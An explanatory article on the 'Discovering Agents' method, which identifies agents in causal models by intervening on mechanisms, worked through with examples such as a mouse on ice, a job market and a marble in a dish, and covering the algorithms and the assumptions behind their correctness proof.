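# Finding where an agent begins and ends by intervening on its environment

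## What question is this test meant to answer?

In the sense shared by economists, philosophers and AI researchers, an agent is something that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a shopper, a firm, a mouse looking for food, or perhaps a chess program. Economics textbooks name the agents at the start, but in real systems nobody has identified them in advance. In machine-learning systems especially, it can be hard to tell which part, if any, is an agent.

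In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, a group based mainly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a way to find out by experiment where an agent begins and ends. They describe agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world" differently. A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. In their adaptation test, an experimenter changes how the world responds to what a system does, gives the system a chance to react, and checks whether its policy changes.

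### Three boundary questions

Suppose an engineer trains a program to play a simple video game. A neural network, which is a large adjustable function, takes in the picture on the screen and outputs a button press. A training loop runs the game many thousands of times and adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to favour whatever earned more points. The game is the environment, which turns button presses into new pictures and points. Together these parts behave like a player trying to score points, but which of them is the player?

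It is hard to say which part of the system is the agent. The network presses the buttons, but once its weights stop changing, it is a fixed mapping from pictures to buttons, and points no longer affect it. The training loop responds to points but never presses a button. Larger systems are harder still. Kenton and colleagues point to reinforcement-learning systems (programs that learn from reward) that combine several components, none of which is an agent alone, and that go through several phases of training with different goals.

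The puzzle contains three separate questions about boundaries.

- **Which variables are choices?** A button press looks like a choice and the game's response to it does not, yet both are outputs of a computation. Some criterion has to tell them apart.
- **Which choices belong to the same agent?** If one network picks the moves and another scores them, an observer could count one player or two.
- **How much of the process that made the system lies inside the line?** A thermostat cannot redesign itself when its surroundings change, but its designers can redesign it, and a trained network stands in a similar relation to its training.

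### A mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs to make such questions precise. They introduce the graphs with the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and goes left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse ends up on the side it aimed for with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, and missing it is worth 0.

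A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. The variables here are the direction the mouse chooses (D), the position where it ends up (X), and whether it gets the cheese (U). The arrows run D → X → U. There is no arrow from D to U, because the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese only by changing its position.

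*Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of influence, in which one variable influences another if setting the first to a different value would change the second. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention, and it differs from observing the variable. Suppose the mouse picks its direction by tossing a coin. Someone who sees it in the left-hand square should be 75% confident that it aimed left, but someone who picks it up and puts it there learns nothing about its aim and should stay at 50%. The mouse's position gives information about its choice but doesn't influence it, so the arrow runs only from choice to position.

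D is a decision variable, something an agent chooses. U is a utility variable, something the agent is optimising. X is a chance variable, which covers everything else. Researchers call a causal graph with these labels a game graph or, if there is only one agent, a causal influence diagram. The rule that governs a decision variable is a decision rule, and an agent's policy is the full set of its decision rules, which for the mouse is just one rule.

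The best decision rule depends on the ice and the cheese. Write p for the probability that the mouse lands where it aims and q for the probability that the cheese is on the right. The average reward for going right is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.70 with the numbers above, and the average reward for going left is 0.30. The difference is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so right is the better choice when p and q are both above one half or both below it. If we move the cheese so that q falls to 0.1, the mouse should go left. If we instead leave the cheese alone but make the floor so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it should also go left, in order to end up on the right.

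Whether the mouse does go left depends on whether it had a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse back on the ice repeatedly, so that it learns from earlier runs. If the experimenter moves the cheese for all the runs, the mouse can adjust. This is a mechanism intervention, which changes how a variable behaves in a way the system can adapt to. If the experimenter instead waits until the mouse has settled into its habits and then, in a single run, lifts the mouse into the left-hand square, the mouse has nothing to adjust to. This is an object-level intervention, which sets a variable's value once, after policies are fixed.

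Nobody disputes the labels in the mouse example, since mice, unlike ice, make choices. Kenton and colleagues object that people often label models of machine-learning systems with as little justification, even though intuition is a much poorer guide there. DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), described the problem as knowing when a causal influence diagram accurately models a training setup. The adaptation test is meant to determine the labels by experiment.

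### Reasons and accidents

The idea behind the test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which predicts what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and expecting it to act on them. Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that agents are moved by reasons, meaning that an agent does something because it expects a certain outcome to follow and finds that outcome desirable. If the action stopped leading to the outcome, the agent would no longer have that reason and should do something else, which an experimenter can check.

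Suppose a firm sets its price to maximise profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm learned of this, it would probably set a different price. Now suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. An engineer trying to reduce the flow of water might have carved the same shape, but if someone widened the pipe, the rock would stay the same and water would run past it. Under the proposed definition, the firm is an agent and the rock is not, even though both are optimal in their current circumstances.

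The firm must have learned of the change, because a firm that keeps its old price when nobody has told it about its customers can still be an agent. A system's failure to adapt therefore counts as evidence against agency only if the system had a way to find out about the change.

Later work by the same circle of researchers still treated adaptation as central. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, say an agent also needs a range of options and some influence on the world, among other things, but they rank doing things for reasons as the most important. Their example is a gardener, Mr Jones, who runs a sprinkler because it makes the grass green and who likely wouldn't bother if the grass needed no water. They use "agency" to mean goal-directedness, or acting *as if* one had preferences, which leaves open whether anything inside the system resembles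 a wish or a belief.

### Judging by behaviour alone

Another group had already turned Dennett's stance into mathematics without any interventions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from a record of a system's inputs and outputs and compare two ways of describing it. A "device" description is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and lets the behaviour follow from pursuing it, with some allowance for mistakes. Let M be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed outputs, and G the average probability that the agent descriptions give to them. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule makes the probability that the system is an agent

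G / (G + M).

In the most general version, the weight given to a device description halves with each extra bit of length. This is why people call the account compression-based. It treats a system as an agent to the extent that a goal gives the shortest summary of what the system does.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were roughly 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach, and an agent taking a detour was a more likely explanation than a device getting there by chance. When the triangle wandered at random, the probability that it was a device was 0.92.

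Kenton and colleagues make two objections. First, if a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, its behaviour is already so short to describe that no goal could shorten the description. Second, because the account depends only on what a system actually does, a system that is optimal by accident, like the rock in the pipe, may count as an agent.

A complicated accident is a better example for the second objection than the rock. The rock does the same thing at every moment, and "do nothing" is about as short as a device description can be, so the calculation is unlikely to favour a goal. Orseau and colleagues say of a falling stone that its path is easier to predict from Newtonian physics than from a desire to reach the ground. But a long table of moves could, by luck, match excellent play in some difficult game. The goal of winning summarises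 the table very concisely, so the table scores as an agent. A player who had worked out the same moves, and who would work out new ones if the rules changed, gets exactly the same score, because no record from one unchanged environment can distinguish the two.

How much that counts against Orseau and colleagues depends on what the word "agent" is for. Anyone who wants to predict a system in familiar conditions can use their score without intervening on anything. Orseau and colleagues are content to apply the intentional stance to the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because its weights look like a huge arbitrary list while "it wants to win" is short. The difference between the lucky table and the thinking player matters most to someone worried about what a system will do once conditions change.

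These accounts also differ in what they assume about the agent's boundary. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, and ask how agent-like it is. Alex Flint's 2020 account of optimisation describes a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states, but, as Kenton and colleagues observe, it doesn't settle which portion of that part is the agent and which is the environment. Kenton and colleagues intend their own proposal to work without anyone knowing in advance who the decision-maker is or what it is optimising.

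### Why the labels matter

The practical motive is safety analysis. *Discovering Agents* grew out of a method for working out a system's incentives from its game graph, which Tom Everitt and colleagues set out in *Agent Incentives* (2021). A central concept in that method is the instrumental control incentive, which an agent has towards a variable if it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes such variables as those an agent is both able and willing to control. In the graph, they must lie on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility, or at the end of one. The mouse has such an incentive towards its position. Mr Jones has one towards the grass. He has none towards the weather, even though it affects the grass, because the sprinkler does not affect the weather.

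The rule takes the decision and the utility as given. If those labels are misplaced, it will return a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a case of this kind in 2019. In an actor-critic system, an actor picks an action and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. A modeller might reasonably treat the critic's prediction as the only decision and its accuracy as the only utility. No path from decision to utility then passes through the state or the reward, so the analysis concludes that the system isn't trying to influence either. Yet in any ordinary sense, the system is trying to raise the reward by changing the state. Kenton and colleagues trace the error to not labelling the actor's action as a decision too. Adding that label removes the false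 reassurance, but it doesn't immediately produce the right answer, because the rule was built for graphs with a single agent and the corrected graph has two.

Their other case concerns recommendation systems, which some worry may push users towards extreme opinions because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the user's actual clicks. In their graph, no path from the recommendation to the utility passes through the user's later, altered opinion, so they found no incentive to alter it and judged the design safe.

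Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose engineers fit the user model to records of how past users behaved. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would differ, and so would the predicted clicks and the trained policy. By the standard of the firm and the rock, such a system adapts to how its recommendations change people, and its influence on them is goal-directed. If the engineers obtained the predictions in some other way, which is probably what Everitt and colleagues had in mind, the original verdict can stand. The same game graph fits both designs because it doesn't show how the engineers built the user model.

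Both cases are thought experiments. Kenton and colleagues reasoned about what would happen if someone retrained a recommender or rewired a critic, and corrected the diagrams accordingly. The test's inventors seem to care most about this use. Under zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarised the paper, a reader asked how much computation the method would need. Everitt replied that its main value lay in clarifying concepts, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant".

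## How does the test recognise a decision?

The graph of the mouse's world, D → X → U, would be the same if a clockwork toy were making the moves. It doesn't show that the mouse, unlike the toy, would choose differently if the ice or the cheese changed. To capture that difference, Kenton and colleagues use a larger graph that treats the rule behind each variable as another variable.

### A variable for every rule

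Their starting point is a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a random term. Write 1 for right and 0 for left, and let U be 1 when the mouse gets the cheese. The mouse's world then has two equations:

X = D with probability p, and 1 − D otherwise.

U = X with probability q, and 1 − X otherwise.

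As before, p is 0.75 and q is 0.9. The choice D has a rule too, but the mouse supplies it.

A mechanised structural causal model adds a mechanism variable for each of these rules. Each of the original, object-level variables has exactly one mechanism variable among its direct causes, which sets how it depends on the other object-level variables. Kenton and colleagues mark mechanisms with a tilde. X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, which p summarises. Ũ is the way the cheese is distributed, which q summarises. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, for example "always go right". An agent that could see something before choosing would have a rule with an entry for each thing it might see.

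Arrows in this graph can join two object-level variables, a mechanism to its own object-level variable, or two mechanisms. Causal modellers usually assume that no arrows join mechanisms. For instance, the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails where there are agents, because a good decision rule depends on how the world responds to the decision. The adaptation test treats this dependence between mechanisms as evidence of a decision.

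In the mouse's graph, arrows run from X̃ and Ũ to D̃. They seem to point backwards in time, since the mouse chooses before it slides or finds any cheese. Kenton and colleagues explain such arrows with a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward each time. The program's rule in the second round depends on its pick and reward in the first, and that reward depended on the reward mechanism. The reward mechanism therefore influences the second-round rule through the first round. If a modeller leaves the first round's outcomes out of the graph and merges the two rounds into one, that influence becomes a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the rule.

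Two agents can also adapt to each other, as a buyer and a seller do, so arrows between mechanisms may form loops, though arrows between object-level variables may not. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) restates the construction as a pair of models. The first is deterministic, may contain loops, and sets the values of all the mechanisms. Those values supply the equations for the second, an ordinary loop-free causal model of the object-level variables.

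### Changing a rule and changing a value

The two layers correspond to the two kinds of intervention. Moving the cheese for every run changes Ũ, while lifting the mouse in a single run changes X but none of the mechanisms.

An experimenter can intervene on a game with several players before they settle on their policies, so that they take the change into account, or afterwards, so that they don't. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) treats the first as changing a mechanism variable and the second as changing an object-level variable.

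The example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system has data on whether the worker has a degree but not on whether the worker is lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if the worker is hard-working and by 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

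One stable outcome is that nobody goes to university, and the system hires applicants without degrees and would reject anyone who had one. Suppose that someone now forces the worker to go to university, and the firm doesn't know. The hiring system applies its old rule and rejects the worker, who ends up with −1.5 on average, the cost of the degree. (In other stable outcomes the system hires graduates, and the forced worker averages 3.5.)

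Suppose instead that a lottery with even odds decides who goes to university, and that the firm learns of it before setting up its system. A degree now indicates nothing about temperament. The firm's average payoff is 0.5 if it hires everyone and −0.5 if it rejects everyone, so it hires everyone, and the worker averages 4.25. If someone had imposed the same lottery without warning on the old system, which rejects graduates, the worker would have averaged only 1.75. The outcomes differ because the firm could change its rule only in the first case. Hammond and colleagues stress that the distinction depends on what the players know when they choose their rules, not on the order of moves in the game.

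In their mechanised games, the modeller first labels the decision and utility variables and states how the agents choose, for instance that each gives the best response to the others. Arrows between mechanisms can then point only at decision rules. Kenton and colleagues instead start with an unlabelled mechanised graph, find the arrows by experiment, and use them to work out the labels.

### Finding the arrows

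Their Algorithm 1 begins with leave-one-out causal discovery. To find out whether a variable W directly influences a variable V, the experimenter fixes every variable except V, changes W alone, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it does for at least one setting of the other variables and one change to W, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V. It repeats this test for every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanisms.

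Holding everything else fixed separates direct from indirect influence. In the job market, changing what the firm gains from each kind of worker would probably change how workers behave, but only because the firm would hire differently. If an experimenter changes the firm's payoffs while holding the hiring rule fixed, the worker's best rule does not change. The firm's payoffs therefore have an arrow to the hiring rule but none to the worker's rule. The method also works when mechanisms form loops, because setting all but one of the variables breaks every loop.

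The mouse's graph has six variables, three at each level, and so 30 ordered pairs. Seven of these pairs have arrows. Two of the arrows are the familiar D → X and X → U, and three others each run from a mechanism to its own variable.

The remaining two arrows, which run from the cheese and ice mechanisms to the mouse's rule, are the important ones. To find the first, the experimenter holds the ice at p = 0.75 and changes q from 0.9 to 0.1. To find the second, they hold the cheese at q = 0.9 and change p from 0.75 to 0.25. Either change cuts the success rate of going right from 70% to 30%, so a mouse that has learned about the change switches to going left.

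The experimenter has to try fixing the other variables in different ways, because some choices can hide an arrow. If the ice is so slippery that p = 0.5, the mouse lands on a random side whatever it does, so moving the cheese gives it no reason to change its rule.

The test takes many experiments. If each of the mouse's six variables had only two possible values, there would be 2⁴ = 16 ways to fix the four variables outside any given pair, and so up to 480 comparisons to cover all 30 pairs. With ten object-level variables and ten mechanisms, the total rises to almost 100 million. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient discovery methods exist but require extra assumptions. They chose this one because its correctness follows directly from the definition of a causal arrow.

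Algorithm 1 also checks its result and reports an error if any arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism. A mouse that changed its habits because it was lifted into the left-hand square a single time would cause such an error, since the value of X in one run would then influence D̃.

### Cutting one link at a time

Both the ice and the cheese affect the mouse's rule, but the mouse's goal is the cheese. The ice matters only because it can hinder the mouse from reaching the cheese. Algorithm 1 distinguishes the two by cutting links between variables and checking whether the mouse still adapts.

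To cut the link from position to cheese, the experimenter changes the cheese mechanism so that the mouse's chance of getting cheese is the same wherever it ends up. Kenton and colleagues call this a structural mechanism intervention, meaning a setting of a variable's mechanism under which the variable ignores its object-level causes. In symbols, a setting ṽ of the mechanism Ṽ is structural if

Pr(V | direct causes of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ)),

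where "do" marks an intervention and the direct causes are the object-level ones. In the mouse's world the simplest way to cut a link is to set its probability to one half. With q = 0.5, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so the mouse's position doesn't matter. With p = 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to land on either side, so its choice doesn't matter.

An arrow from one mechanism W̃ to another mechanism Ṽ is terminal if it passes two checks. The own-sake check cuts W off from everything it directly affects, and the arrow passes if Ṽ still responds to W̃. This means that whatever is adapting cares about W itself and not just about something W leads to. The purpose check cuts V off from everything it directly affects, and the arrow passes if Ṽ stops responding to W̃. This means that V's rule was changing for the sake of V's effects.

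The own-sake check succeeds if Ṽ responds under at least one way of making the cut. The purpose check is stricter and fails if Ṽ responds under even one way.

The table shows what the mouse faces in each experiment.

| Situation | p | q | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| Cheese moved | 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
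| Ice changed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |
| Position cut off from cheese | 0.75 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | neither |
| Same cut, ice changed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | neither |
| Choice cut off from position | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | neither |
| Same cut, cheese moved | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | neither |

The first arrow to test runs from the cheese mechanism to the mouse's rule. The own-sake check cuts U off from everything it affects. U affects nothing else in the graph, so there is nothing to cut. Moving the cheese still makes the mouse switch sides, so the arrow passes. The purpose check cuts the mouse's choice off from the mouse's position. Moving the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to prefer either direction, so its rule stays the same and the arrow passes again. Because it passes both checks, the arrow is terminal.

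The purpose check also has to hold for other ways of making the cut. Suppose the experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square in every run, whatever it chose. Moving the cheese then lowers the mouse's chance of a meal from 90% to 10%. But that chance is the same whichever way the mouse tries to go, so its rule still doesn't change.

The arrow from the ice mechanism fails the own-sake check, so it is not terminal. The mouse's position X affects U, so the experimenter cuts the position off from the cheese and then changes the ice. Both directions succeed half the time before and after the change, so the mouse no longer adapts to the ice.

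These results rely on Kenton and colleagues' assumption that agents break ties in a fixed order. If a mouse switched sides at random whenever the two were equally good, the experimenter could mistake a random switch for a response to the intervention.

The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Because p and q play identical roles in this formula, and setting either to one half makes the advantage zero, no table of payoffs could show whether the mouse is after the ice or the cheese. The test treats ice and cheese differently because of the causal graph, in which position leads to cheese and cheese leads to nothing further.

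The mouse must also be able to learn about each cut, which is why the cuts are mechanism interventions. Suppose the experimenter instead let the mouse form its habits first, then made the cheese independent of the mouse's position for a single test run. A mouse that had learned on the original ice would still go right, and one that had learned on the slippier ice would still go left, even though the choice no longer affected whether it got the cheese. The ice would appear to matter to the mouse for its own sake, and the experimenter would wrongly mark the ice's arrow as terminal.

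The result would be different for a mouse that likes the right-hand square because it is warm, whether or not it finds cheese there. When the experimenter cuts position off from cheese, this mouse still goes right on the original ice, and still goes left on the slippier ice in order to slide right. The arrow from the ice mechanism now passes the own-sake check. It also passes the purpose check, because the mouse would have no reason to adapt if its choice had no effect on its position. Both arrows are terminal, so the test has detected a second thing that the mouse wants.

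The purpose check matters most when one mechanism responds to another without anyone choosing anything. In the recommendation system whose user model engineers fit to past records, there is an arrow from the mechanism for users' altered opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. This arrow fails the check. Predicted clicks don't affect anything else in the graph, so the check has nothing to cut, and their mechanism still responds to the mechanism for users' opinions. A variable that affects nothing can never count as a decision.

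Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent slightly differently. They call a mechanism an agent, relative to a given utility function, if it gives a best response in every situation. They point out that this makes everything an agent, since any behaviour maximises a constant utility. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if some change to the other mechanisms would change its rule. Taken literally, this definition still counts the predicted clicks as a non-trivial agent, because their mechanism does change and they maximise a constant utility, but the purpose check excludes them.

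### From arrows to labels

After Algorithm 1 marks the terminal arrows, Algorithm 2 labels V a decision and W a utility for each terminal arrow from W̃ to Ṽ. It labels every remaining variable a chance variable, then removes the mechanisms and keeps the arrows between object-level variables, which gives a game graph. A further step uses the terminal arrows to work out which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent.

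For the original mouse, the only terminal arrow runs from Ũ to D̃. The algorithm therefore labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable, the labels the modeller would have chosen by intuition. Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct game graph under certain assumptions.

The non-terminal arrows are still informative once the labels are in place. The arrow from the ice mechanism shows that the mouse takes the ice into account when going for the cheese, even though it has no interest in the ice itself. Removing the mechanisms discards these arrows, including the one from users' opinions to predicted clicks.

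Kenton and colleagues also apply the procedure to a program that chooses a move at each step, where a human may override the move before it takes effect. Each step has one variable for the move the program chose and another for the move that actually happened. They draw an arrow from the mechanism that governs overriding to the program's decision rule, because a program that ignored what it knew about the overrides would generally do worse. They label both of the program's choices as decisions, the reward as a utility, and the moves that actually happened as chance variables.

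An earlier diagram of the same situation, by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, placed the program's policy among the ordinary variables, with an arrow to it from the override. A reader could take that arrow to mean that the program sees whether the human is about to override a particular move. The mechanised graph uses different kinds of arrow for adapting to a rule and observing an event. In it, the program's policy depends on how overriding generally works, while each individual choice depends only on the state of the game.

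Compagno and Zennaro (2026) describe another way to find agents in causal models in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*. They first look in ordinary data for correlations that the causal graph can't explain, such as a heater being on whenever the weather is cold. They then intervene on an action's effects to find out which of them the agent intended.

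### A chain with no agent

The test should also be able to find that there is no agent. Kenton and colleagues check this on a chain with no decisions, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. For example, X could be the altitude of a pond, Y the temperature of the air above it, and Z whether the pond freezes.

The graph X → Y → Z has the same shape as the mouse's D → X → U, so the experimenter can't tell them apart by their object-level arrows and tests for the six possible arrows between mechanisms. Adding antifreeze to the pond changes how freezing depends on temperature, but it doesn't change the pond's altitude or how temperature depends on altitude. Changing how temperature depends on altitude doesn't alter the freezing point of the water. In none of the six experiments does one mechanism respond to a change in another, so Algorithm 1 draws only the two object-level arrows and an arrow from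 each mechanism to its own variable. Because there are no terminal arrows, Algorithm 2 labels every variable a chance variable and returns an ordinary causal graph.

With the same ice and cheese, a clockwork toy that always goes right can match the mouse exactly. Like the mouse, it reaches the cheese in 70% of runs. If an experimenter carried either of them to the left-hand square in one run, it would have a 10% chance of getting the cheese. The two differ only when the ice or the cheese changes permanently. If p falls to 0.25, the mouse learns to go left and still succeeds 70% of the time, while the toy keeps going right and succeeds 30% of the time.

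Showing that a system contains no agent takes more work than showing that it contains one. A single change of rule that produces a response establishes an arrow, but an arrow is absent only if no change the experimenter could have made would produce a response. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Going right then succeeds 55% of the time instead of 70%, but it is still the better choice, so the mouse keeps going right. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the mouse was clockwork.

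## When is its answer provably correct?

Kenton and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the two algorithms give the right answer for a certain class of systems. They suppose that the system really is a game, so there is a fact about which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which agent each belongs to. The experimenter doesn't know these facts and sees only how the variables respond to every possible intervention. If the game meets five assumptions, Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 returns its true graph, with the right arrows, labels and division into agents.

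### The five assumptions

- Agents are separable. Draw a line from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it can affect without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected cluster must then be one whole agent, with at least one decision and one utility.
- Agents play optimally. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes, each agent adopts the best rule for its own utilities given how the others behave, and its rule is best even for situations that never come up.
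- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good rules.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- Mechanism interventions are unrestricted. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes.

Kenton and colleagues consider separability the restrictive assumption and call the others more benign. They adopt it because an agent whose decisions fell into two unconnected clusters could reason about each cluster separately, and no experiment could distinguish it from two agents. The assumption excludes, for example, a human and a robot who share a single utility. Optimal play is also a demanding assumption, because agents must learn of every change and respond perfectly, which few real systems do.

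The paper's mathematical appendix also assumes that the mechanisms settle into exactly one stable state however the experimenter intervenes. Many games violate this assumption. Jørgensen and colleagues work through a standard example in which two people choose between the opera and a football match. If both go to the opera, the first person gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to the match, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they go to different places, both get nothing. The game has three stable outcomes, in which both go to the opera, both go to the match, or each picks their own favourite with probability two thirds.

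The appendix's assumption is probably stronger than the proof needs, because every comparison in Algorithm 1 fixes all variables but one. Once the other player's rule is fixed, a player who breaks ties in a fixed order has only one rule to choose.

### How the proof works

To show that the algorithms find every decision, Kenton and colleagues have the experimenter simplify the game. Because agents are separable, any decision D has a path to some utility U of the same agent. The experimenter makes each variable on that path copy the one before it, so that U equals D, and stops D from affecting anything else.

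For the mouse, this means ice that never causes a slip (p = 1) and cheese that is always on the right (q = 1). An optimal mouse goes right, because that always succeeds and going left never does. The experimenter then reverses the last link by always putting the cheese on the left (q = 0), and the mouse switches to going left. It would switch even if the experimenter had cut U off from everything that U affects, so the arrow from U's mechanism to the mouse's rule passes the own-sake check.

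For the purpose check, the experimenter cuts D off from everything it affects. Every rule then earns the same, so an agent that breaks ties in a fixed order doesn't change its rule when the cheese moves. The arrow is therefore terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels D a decision. The argument doesn't depend on the numbers the mouse originally faced, only on the experimenter being able to reach the easy version of the game.

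The algorithms also never label anything other than a decision as a decision, because that label requires an incoming terminal arrow and, by assumption, only decisions have those.

Every real utility gets its label through the easy game just described. To show that nothing else gets one, take a variable that is not a utility, such as the mouse's position X, and suppose a terminal arrow ran from its mechanism to another mechanism. That other mechanism must be a decision rule, because only decisions have incoming terminal arrows. An optimal agent with fixed tie-breaking changes its rule only if the utility it can expect has changed. The experimenter holds every other mechanism fixed, so a change to X's mechanism could affect the agent's utility only through X. But X is not a utility, and the own-sake check has cut it off from everything it affects. The agent therefore has no reason to change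 its rule, so the arrow can't exist.

An arrow into a decision marks something the agent can see when it chooses. The agent might ignore it, but the experimenter can impose a rule that depends on it, so the algorithm still finds the arrow. Terminal arrows join only decisions and utilities of the same agent. Separability ensures that they connect all of an agent's decisions and utilities into one cluster, so following these arrows recovers the agents.

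### Finding decisions without ruling out mistakes

An experimenter who only wants to avoid missing a decision can get by with less. Kenton and colleagues list four conditions under which Algorithm 2 will identify a decision, though it may also label other things as decisions:

- The recorded variables include the agent's utility, or something on the path to it.
- That variable matters enough to the agent for its mechanism to shape what the agent does.
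- Some available mechanism intervention would change the agent's best policy.
- The agent has a way to respond to that intervention.

Suppose an experimenter records the mouse's choice and position but knows nothing about the cheese. Changing the ice still makes the mouse switch sides, and it stops switching when its choice no longer affects its position, so the test identifies the choice as a decision. The test also labels the mouse's position a utility, because the graph includes nothing further along the path.

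Kenton and colleagues give no proof for this list, and it also seems to need consistent tie-breaking. If an agent's rule changed during the purpose check, when nothing was at stake, the agent would lose its terminal arrow and therefore its decision label.

A simple physical system can produce a false positive. Suppose someone repeatedly drops a marble at the same spot in a shallow dish and records where it comes to rest and how high that point is. The resting place affects the height, and the shape of the dish is the mechanism that determines how. Tilting the dish to the left or right makes the marble come to rest on that side, so the mechanism for the resting place responds to the mechanism for height. Height affects nothing else in the graph, so the arrow from the height mechanism to the resting-place mechanism passes the own-sake check.

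To stop the resting place from affecting the marble's height, the experimenter makes the dish flat and level. The marble then stays where it lands, whether the dish is on the floor or on a table, so the arrow passes the purpose check too. Algorithm 2 labels the resting place a decision and the height a utility, as though the marble were trying to get as low as possible.

### How much the theorem already assumes

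Theorem 1 doesn't cover the marble, because the assumption about terminal arrows excludes it. This assumption nearly stipulates that the test has no false positives. A system with no agents, such as the pond, has no decisions or utilities, so the assumptions about separability, optimal play and tie-breaking have nothing to apply to. The guarantee that the algorithms will find no agent is just the assumption that no mechanism in the pond has an incoming terminal arrow.

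The meaning of the assumption depends on how "decision" is defined. If a decision is a choice made by something with a goal, regardless of the test's result, then the assumption is a claim about the world that could be false. The test can't check it, because a terminal arrow is its only evidence of a decision. If a decision is instead defined as any variable whose mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, the assumption is automatically true, and the marble is an agent. Kenton and colleagues offer their method as a formal definition of agents, but they also state the assumption as a substantive one, a weak form of a widely used principle about causal mechanisms.

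The test's answer depends on how the modeller draws the graph. One could argue that the marble's graph should treat the shape of the dish as an ordinary variable, with arrows to both the resting place and the height. No mechanism would then respond to any other, and the test would find no agent. But redrawing the mouse's graph in the same way would stop the test from identifying the mouse as an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the original proposal doesn't settle what makes a variable a mechanism. In their version of the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent if the modeller includes mechanism variables and finds none if the modeller expresses the same causal model without them.

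The rest of Theorem 1 is less open to this objection. The proof that the algorithms find every decision uses only the other four assumptions. The proof about utilities uses the disputed assumption only to exclude mechanisms that are not decision rules, then shows that the own-sake check separates what an agent wants from what it merely uses.

These results cover the error Christiano pointed out in the actor-critic system, a missing decision. A modeller who knows such a system's code can be fairly confident that it contains no marbles, and can use the test to make sure the diagram isn't missing a decision.

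### From a game graph back to experiments

The translation also works in the other direction. Given a game graph, Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 3 works out which arrows between mechanisms an experimenter should find. To do this, it must determine which rules matter to which decisions. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch studied this question in 2003, calling it strategic relevance. One decision rule is strategically relevant to another if changing the first can change which choice of the second is best. Later researchers extended the idea to the rules behind all variables.

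Koller and Milch also found a way to read strategic relevance off the graph. To check whether the rule behind a variable V matters to a decision D, add a new variable V̂ that stands for the rule and has a single arrow, to V. The rule is relevant if

V̂ is not d-separated from U_D given D and Pa_D,

where U_D is the set of the agent's utilities that D can affect and Pa_D is what the agent sees when it chooses. D-separation is a standard criterion for reading off a graph whether, once some variables are known, two others can still carry information about each other. In plain words, if we already know what the agent saw and did, could learning V's rule still change how much utility we expect it to get?

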